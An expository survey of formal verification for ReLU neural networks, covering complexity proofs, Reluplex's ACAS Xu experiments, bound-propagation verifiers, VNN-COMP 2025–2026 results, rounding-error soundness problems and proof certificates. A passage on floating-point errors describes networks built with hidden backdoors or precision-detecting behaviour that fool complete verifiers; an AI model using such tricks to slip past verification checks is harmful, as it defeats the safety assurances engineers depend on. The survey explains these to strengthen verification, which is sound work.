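A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r".

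To show that verification is at least as hard as 3SAT, one builds a network that checks the clauses. It has one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause whose alternatives have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

Each clause's result is 0 if all three of its alternatives are false and 1 if at least one is true. The output y is the sum of these results, so with k clauses, y equals k exactly when every clause is true. A solver that could quickly decide whether y can equal k could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

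However, a network's inputs can be fractions. The clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" contradict each other, yet with an input of 0.5 both expressions equal 1 and y reaches 2. The construction therefore needs an extra part that rejects every input except 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues proposed computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requiring the result to be between 0 and ε. They stated that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass.

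Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that every input between 0 and 1 passes. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs are inactive and the result is 0, which the requirement allows. They replace the expression with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and require it to equal 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance from x to ½, so the only inputs that pass are exactly 0 and exactly 1.

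Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that verification belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the violating input as the short proof, since anyone can run the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they had not shown that some violating input can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which nodes are active as the proof. Given that list, the query is a linear problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Standard results on linear problems also supply the missing limit on the digits. The original claim was therefore true, but both halves of its proof needed repair.

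Their proof also shows that the ReLUs make the problem hard. If the number of ReLUs is below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is. Bollig notes that if a network has no ReLUs at all, the query is a single linear problem.

Few other restrictions make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is still NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For n letters, with every input between 0 and 1, their network adds up the distances of the inputs from ½ and subtracts ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) for each clause. Each distance reaches its maximum of ½ only when the input is 0 or 1, and each false clause lowers the output. The output can therefore equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The problem also remains hard if every weight and constant is one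 of just three values, a negative number, zero and a positive number.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for deep networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four nodes per layer. With one node per layer, the problem takes polynomial time. Simple enumeration methods have a running time whose exponent grows with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that no method can do essentially better on several problems of this kind, including deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights.

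A SAT answer is also easier for a person to check than an UNSAT answer. A violating input is a short proof of SAT, but there is no known kind of proof of UNSAT that is short for every network. Bollig explains that deciding that no violation exists is coNP-complete.

These proofs concern the worst case. They use networks that encode logic puzzles, whereas real networks are trained for other purposes, so the theory doesn't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Finding out requires trying to verify it.

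### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers. They arbitrarily chose two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and wrote eight simple queries, each checking whether one output could reach a given value. All eight queries had solutions. They gave each solver up to four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
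| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 9 seconds, and 93 seconds for one |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |

Gurobi is a commercial optimisation program, and the other four competitors are SMT solvers. To describe a ReLU to Gurobi, Katz and colleagues gave each node two binary variables, "on" and "off", exactly one of which had to be 1. They added inequalities with a very large constant, which forced the output to equal the input when "on" was 1 and to be 0 when "off" was 1. According to the logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of a built-in ReLU and their use of exact arithmetic.

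This is good evidence that treating ReLUs specially helped on these networks. But the comparison was small, and every query had a solution, so it did not test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists. Faster verifiers have since appeared, but Reluplex has also been used as a component of other methods. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues apply it to the last layers of a network that reads handwritten digits. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that the label stayed the same when each input to those layers changed by up to 0.2. At 0.3, it found a combination of inputs that the network labelled 5. The proof concerns features that the earlier layers extract from the image, so it does not directly show how much the pixels can change before the label does.

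The main experiment covered ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks. Some apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 372,903 |
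| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
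| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| Intruder far away, previous advisory "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

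Reluplex checked 171 cases, each pairing one rule with one network. It proved 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. The two "straight ahead" rules do not cover the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Presumably a turn is not yet necessary in those encounters.

Besides the 35 violations that the researchers judged acceptable, Reluplex found one that mattered. It returned an input with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left" for which the network, unlike the lookup table, advised neither "weak left" nor "clear of conflict". Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining the network.

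The size of the region seems to have made a large difference. The rule about an approaching intruder covers a narrow slice of encounters, with distances that vary by only 300 feet, and Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network on average to check it. The rule about strong turns covers every angle and heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet, and Reluplex did not finish checking it. The splits were still very few compared with 2³⁰⁰. For each rule, Katz and colleagues recorded the largest number of splits in force at once, averaged over the networks tested. The highest average was 69, out of 300 ReLUs.

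The local robustness tests show the effect of size more directly, because only the radius changed. For one of the five inputs, Reluplex proved robustness at a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds. At 0.025 it took 221 seconds, at 0.05 about 22 minutes, and at 0.1 about four hours. For another input, the time rose from 1 second to 14 minutes over the same range. A wider box probably leaves more nodes whose state the bounds cannot determine. However, for one input that was not robust at the larger radii, the solver took about ten minutes to prove that there was no violating input at 0.025, but only 24 seconds to find one at 0.05.

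## What full automation gains, and how far it scales

Reluplex took hours or even days on some of the ACAS Xu properties, but it needed no human help with the proofs. Later verifiers are much faster and are also fully automatic. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, a script gives each tool a network file, a property file and a time limit. The tool then proves the property, returns an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

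When the solver finds an input that violates the property, an engineer can decide whether the behaviour matters and, if so, add similar cases to the training data. After retraining, the engineer reruns the check on the new network, usually without changing the property. Some developers have built this loop into their training software. Ladner and colleagues describe one such package, cersyve, for networks meant to certify that a controller is safe.

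The tools are less convenient outside the competition, where developers cannot adapt them to known benchmarks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by about three brightness steps out of 255. Most had dozens of settings, and some did not support certain kinds of layer. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors, but only 42 were solved by all five. No tool was best in every case, so a user may have to try several.

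### Why nobody writes these proofs by hand

In Turing's factorial program, one variable counts and another holds the product so far, so a proof can follow the purpose of each variable. Bollig's tidy network is just as easy to follow.

A trained network has no such plan. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). Training adjusted them all together to reduce the total error, and nobody gave individual nodes a task such as comparing two speeds. A person writing a proof by hand would have to work through combinations of active and inactive nodes, with long decimals in every inequality. Retraining would change the weights, so the proof would no longer apply.

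Two-level lattice networks are one exception. Their ReLUs pick out maxima and minima from a list of linear functions, and the designer knows which ones. Specialised algorithms can use this structure to verify these networks quickly. However, most networks of practical interest come from ordinary training and don't have this structure.

### Enclosing a ReLU in a triangle

The fastest verifiers now use linear bound propagation rather than relying mainly on simplex. For each output, this method calculates two linear functions of the inputs, an upper bound and a lower bound.

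The difficult nodes are the unstable ones, whose input b can be negative or positive within the box. Suppose b lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises from 0 to u. A straight line between the two ends of this graph never passes below it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the resulting bound:

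ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(b) is at least 0 and at least b. These two lower bounds and the linear upper bound enclose a triangle, and replacing the exact function with this triangle is called the triangle relaxation. The relaxation is sound because the triangle contains the whole graph. The triangle also contains points off the graph, so a bound may be looser than necessary.

The relaxation settles the query on which Reluplex had to split. That query asks whether y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can reach 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. For both nodes, l is −1 and u is 1, so

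ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The right-hand sides add up to 1 for every x, so y is at most 1 and the answer is UNSAT without any split. This is tighter than the maximum of 2 from the interval bounds, because the linear bounds keep x as a variable and it cancels in the sum.

CROWN, a method published in 2018, applies this idea to whole networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing the values in each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, until the bounds depend only on the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the benefit with two inputs between −1 and 1. One node computes their sum and another their difference. Adding the two nodes gives twice the first input, which lies between −2 and 2. CROWN finds exactly this range, while interval bounds give −4 to 4.

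CROWN's lower bound is a single line through the origin, ReLU(b) ≥ αb, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. The choice of slope can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose we want to prove that y + x/2 cannot fall below −0.1 in the same network. If both nodes have the same slope, their lower bounds cancel and leave x/2, which can be as low as −0.5, too low to prove the property. With a slope of 0 for the first node and ½ for the second, y is at least −x/2, so y + x/2 is at least 0 and cannot fall below −0.1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

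### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

Some true properties cannot be proved without a split, even with the best slopes. For example, suppose two nodes receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the output is the first node minus the second, which is always 0. At x = 0, the triangles allow the first node to be ½ and the second to be 0, so the relaxation cannot rule out an output of ½. After a split at x = 0, both nodes are active in one branch and inactive in the other, and the output is exactly 0 in each.

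Verifiers handle such cases by branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole query and stop if these prove the property. Otherwise, they split on an unstable node or cut the input box in two, then compute new bounds for each part. They discard a part once its bounds rule out a violation, and return SAT if they find a violating input.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that when a verifier splits on a node, assuming the node is inactive excludes some inputs, but CROWN bounds each node separately and cannot use that information to bound the others. Its successor, β-CROWN, adds the assumption to the bound with a multiplier β. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the branch assumes x ≤ 0. The original range gives only x ≤ 1. But if β is at least 0, −βx is never negative in this branch, so x ≤ x − βx. With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.

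This method computes the bounds for many branches as one large batch of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly, instead of solving a separate linear problem for each branch. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the software can process up to hundreds of thousands of branches in a single pass. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these techniques, has won every competition since 2021.

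### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou is the direct successor to Reluplex. It still uses simplex and delays splitting on ReLUs, but it deduces more about which nodes are active and accepts sigmoid functions and max-pooling. Reluplex repairs violations of f = ReLU(b) one pair (b, f) at a time. Marabou 2.0 can instead add up the sizes of all the violations and try to reduce the total to zero.

König's tests suggest that the GPU methods do better on harder networks. On 400 queries about digit classifiers with max-pooling, Marabou solved five, while at least one of three GPU tools solved 128. The comparison is not quite even, because a GPU costs more and each tool uses a whole GPU for one query, while an ordinary processor can run a separate query on each core. Marabou did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competitions.

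NeuralSAT keeps the architecture of an SMT solver but replaces simplex in the main search. Its SAT part chooses whether each node is active or inactive, and its theory solver computes bounds to check whether that choice is possible. If it is not, NeuralSAT records the conflict as a new clause, such as "node 5 is inactive or node 9 is active". This clause rules out the same combination everywhere else in the search, so one contradiction can remove many branches. Its developers say that it works on a wide range of benchmarks without tuning.

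### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The VNN-COMP organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns zero and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 16 benchmarks in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 main track had 24.

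| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 solved (of 2,699) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
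| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 |

Seven tools took part in the 2025 ranking. Under a second scoring that year, which accepted slightly more counterexamples, only NNV and nnenum swapped places. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth in 2026, partly because penalties for wrong or missing counterexamples left it with no points on two benchmarks.

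The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines several established techniques with its own branch-and-bound search on a GPU, and it finished ahead of tools that other teams had developed for years.

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. The organisers allow 116 seconds for each of its 186 queries, which include the five that Reluplex never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186. Many of α,β-CROWN's recorded proofs took about two seconds, excluding startup time.

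SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a violating input, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. In 2026 it found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Splitting therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for finding violations. The gap in proofs would probably be smaller on ordinary queries, because the designers of several image benchmarks removed every image that CROWN could handle alone. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between scalability and completeness.

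The winner left 209 queries in the main track unsolved. Of these, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks, including 77 about vision transformers and 40 about classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to two values, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

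Progress over the year was uneven. On CIFAR-100, the number of queries α,β-CROWN solved rose from 129 to 160 out of 200. The number rose from 175 to 177 on TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, and fell from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers. Small differences mean little because at least some queries change each year.

The second track in 2026 included new benchmarks on adaptive cruise control and on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. The winner solved all 245 queries in this track, but it found violations in 154 of them. All 50 monotonicity properties were false, so that benchmark did not test whether the tools could prove monotonicity.

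### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a verifier will succeed. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
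| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The tool solved every query about VGG-16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. Some of those queries change only one pixel, which probably leaves most nodes stable. The vision transformers use operations that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines, and the benchmark's designers filtered out the easy images. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, but this benchmark contains few known violations that would expose a wrong answer. Even the tiny drone controller was hard for most tools. PyRAT, which came third overall, solved eight of the 80 queries about it.

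ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator, provides more direct evidence. Given a network and a property, it rewrites the network to have more unstable nodes while computing exactly the same function. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. Of 120 queries, some original and some rewritten, α,β-CROWN solved all of them and SuperSimple solved 52.

The size of the input region matters too. When a network has only a few inputs, verifiers can often cover a large region. The 12 cersyve queries include every state of a control system, described by two to six numbers, and three tools solved them all. With thousands of inputs, the region usually has to be tiny. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255.

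Memory use, by contrast, depends directly on the network's size. Bound propagation normally keeps the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a test network with one hidden layer and about 1.1 billion weights. This took 26.8 GB on one GPU, or 13.5 GB on each of two GPUs sharing the work. The experiment did not test whether the bounds were tight enough to prove a useful property. They also found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

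These advances do not make it feasible to verify today's language models. In November 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. That model has 27 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many as VGG-16 and over 350,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. The vision transformers are the closer comparison, because language models are transformers too. Those networks have only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard operation to make them easier to verify, but the best tools still left many of the queries unsolved.

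### Training networks that are easier to verify

If ordinary networks are too hard to verify, developers can train networks that are easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training examples. Certified training also reduces an upper bound on the error anywhere in a small box around each example. The training program often calculates this upper bound from interval bounds. Simple bounds are fairly tight for the resulting network.

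Researchers judge these networks by certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines this as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness. It can never exceed accuracy under attack, because an attack may miss a violation that exists. The usual test networks have seven layers, and the usual datasets are handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

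Certified training makes verification possible for many more images, but the resulting classifiers are less accurate on unaltered ones. It produced the two CIFAR-10 classifiers mentioned earlier, with certified accuracies of 66% for changes of 2/255 and 35% for 8/255. Ladner and colleagues report that these classifiers got only 83.5% and 57.2% of the unaltered images right, whereas ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right. For changes of 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a different approach, Lipschitz-based methods, as the best available. These methods limit how quickly the outputs can change as the inputs do.

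Certified training does not remove the verification bottleneck either. At 2/255, a wider version of the same network raised ordinary accuracy to 85.4%, but certified accuracy fell to 60.3%. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 14.3% of them, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier could not determine whether it is within the time limit.

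α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries across six such networks, spending about 35 days of computing time on them without an answer. Researchers already use powerful hardware for this work, such as the machines with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each described in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University made a new benchmark from 60 of the queries, including 18 that had timed out. The winner solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

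## What an UNSAT answer guarantees

An engineer can check a SAT answer by running the network on the violating input that the solver returns. An UNSAT answer includes no such input, so unless the solver also writes out a proof, the engineer has to trust that it ruled out every input correctly.

That trust can be misplaced for three reasons. The solver may contain a programming error. It may draw a false conclusion because it rounds numbers as it calculates. Or its answer may be right about the network as a mathematical function but wrong about the program that runs on the aircraft, which also rounds.

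### Bugs that leave no trace

Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of Reluplex are sound, but their proof does not cover the code that implements them. Modern verifiers have much more code than Reluplex had, including GPU routines and often a commercial optimisation program.

Ladner and colleagues list 955 wrong results for Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers caught this because they run the network on every counterexample. This check would not have caught a similar bug in the code that concludes UNSAT, because an UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample.

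In most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the organisers accept an UNSAT answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore incurs the 150-point penalty only if someone finds the violation. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and answers UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the organisers still credited it with 115 proofs on the ACAS Xu benchmark and gave it no penalties there.

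Benchmarks with known answers are a stricter test. SoundnessBench, designed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks with planted violations that the usual gradient-based attacks have difficulty finding. If a verifier wrongly proves one of these properties, the known counterexample exposes the error. Of the 60 queries in 2026, α,β-CROWN found violations in 45, Vibecheck in 39 and CORA in none. CORA proved 14 properties and gave no answer on the rest, as a sound but limited tool should. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN one.

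Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 3SAT formulas into networks with a construction like the one used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Half of its 100 formulas are satisfiable. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on it and CORA received one.

Excluding Agate, the tools received 180 penalties in the main track. The total includes penalties for missing and invalid counterexamples, so fewer than 180 were for false proofs. NeuralSAT and nnenum received 152 of the penalties, mostly on the sentence classifiers. Five tools received none, including Vibecheck, whose code an AI agent wrote. That is encouraging, but these tools could still have made errors that nobody caught.

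Developers can also test a verifier's internal calculations. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it has computed. A value outside its bounds shows that the verifier has a bug, even if its final answer is right.

### Rounding inside the solver

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits and double precision about sixteen. Consider a network with one hidden node:

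y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

For any x between 0 and 1, y equals x. But in single precision, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and y comes out as 0. A verifier using single precision could therefore "prove" that y never exceeds 0.5, even though the same network run in double precision would return 1 for x = 1.

Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but a long simplex run can accumulate small rounding errors, especially when it divides by numbers close to zero. If these errors push a lower bound just above an upper bound, the solver closes a branch that may contain a real violation.

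To guard against this, Reluplex regularly recalculates its variables from the original equations and rebuilds the tableau if the accumulated error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these measures do not ensure soundness. Computing with exact fractions would, but it is much slower.

Such errors can be exploited. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) started from a trained network and searched for inputs at which a complete verifier had wrongly declared it robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks with a hidden backdoor that the verifier missed because of rounding. The backdoor requires a dishonest supplier, but Jia and Rinard's result shows that an honestly trained network can also be affected.

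A verifier can account for floating-point rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The true value then stays between the bounds, although they become slightly looser. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but do not claim this for GPUs.

### The network that runs is not quite the network in the proof

Even a solver that makes no errors proves properties only of an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. In the example above, it would correctly prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, but on single-precision hardware the network would return 0.

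The order of operations also affects the result. In single precision, adding x to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and adding x last gives x. Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the same network file can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

This caused trouble in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, tools received 433 more penalties in the main track, 382 of them for SobolBox. Each tool's number of accepted UNSAT answers fell by exactly as many as its penalties rose, so the added penalties were all for UNSAT answers that had been accepted without the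 tolerance. Some of those properties may well hold in exact arithmetic.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. When a constraint was relaxed, one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a "violation" of the relaxed one. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot be used to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer. The organisers run every counterexample with the same version of the same software. This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues note that the reference run also rounds and may differ from the exact result.

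Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that careful rounding in the verifier does not solve this problem, because bounds that contain the exact output may not contain the output that a particular machine computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

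For an ordinary network, an engineer can reduce the risk by requiring a margin, for example that the winning score lead by at least 0.001. Rounding is then unlikely to reverse the result. A margin helps little against a network designed to magnify rounding errors, such as the one above, where the error is as large as the output.

Quantization makes a larger change. Developers often store weights with only a few bits each to save memory and time. If a weight has to be a multiple of one eighth, 0.33 becomes 0.375. This produces a different network, so a proof about the original does not apply to it. The engineer has to verify the quantized version or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's.

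### A certificate for one case

A solver can address bugs and its own rounding errors by producing a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. SAT and SMT solvers already produced certificates for other kinds of problems.

Their method relies on Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear equations and inequalities. Suppose every equation in a list has 0 on its right-hand side, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. Then either some values satisfy all the equations and bounds, or there is a list of multipliers, one for each equation, that proves no values do. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a left-hand side that is negative for all values within the bounds, so it cannot equal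 0.

Take the earlier query about whether the absolute-value network can reach 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1, and suppose the first node is active and the second is inactive. Three of the equations are:

b₁ − x = 0
f₁ − b₁ = 0
f₁ + f₂ − y = 0

With the multipliers −1, −1 and 1, they add up to

x + f₂ − y = 0.

But x is at most 1, f₂ is 0 and y is at least 1.5, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5. The three multipliers are the whole certificate for this case, and anyone can check them by hand without knowing how the solver found them.

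### Joining the cases in a proof tree

A complete certificate has to cover every case. It takes the form of a tree that follows the solver's splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. If the solver split on both nodes, the tree would have four ends, or leaves:

| First node | Second node | Sum of the equations | Highest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −y = 0 | −1.5 |
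| active | inactive | x + f₂ − y = 0 | −0.5 |
| inactive | active | f₁ − x − y = 0 | −0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | f₁ + f₂ − y = 0 | −1.5 |

Every case is impossible, and together they cover all inputs, so the query is UNSAT.

The solver can avoid the second split, because the first node's state determines the second's. If the first node is active, multipliers can prove that b₂ is at most 0. The next step, concluding that the second node outputs 0, depends on how ReLU works, so multipliers can't prove it. The certificate records this step as a lemma, with the multipliers that prove the bound on b₂ and the name of the ReLU rule the solver applied. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

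Producing the multipliers takes little extra work, because simplex only combines the equations it started with and the solver records how it formed each row. The solver may also tighten thousands of bounds, and storing a separate proof of each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a bound improves, the new list replaces the old one.

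The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that each split covers both states of a node, and that every lemma and leaf is valid. It mostly multiplies and adds and never divides, which helps limit rounding errors.

### What certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested the method on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. Producing certificates increased its running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the queries. But the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown relative to the full version of Marabou was probably larger.

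Of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates, 77 failed the check. They came from 16 queries, with 55 from a single query. The researchers passed the failed leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver, which took less than 20 seconds to show that each one was UNSAT. Marabou's answers were therefore right, although parts of its proofs were wrong. The experiment also suggests that a fast solver could do most of the search in practice, leaving a slower, more precise one to settle the few cases where rounding causes errors.

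Memory is a bigger obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) repeated the 180 queries with 16 GB of memory, and 57 ran out. Most of the stored lemmas were unnecessary. Their method traces back from each leaf to the lemmas it depends on and deletes the rest.

A further step removes lemmas that a leaf uses but does not need. In the last row of the table above, the left-hand side is at most −1.5. If a lemma had lowered that bound by only 1, the leaf would still be valid without it, because the bound would still be negative, at −0.5. The next table shows the average effect of both steps on the queries that every version solved. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

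| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

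For the digit classifier, solving took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking the original proofs took longer. Shrinking the proofs made checking faster than solving, but it raised the average solving time to 1,583 seconds. On ACAS Xu, shrinking the proofs raised the solving time by about 11%.

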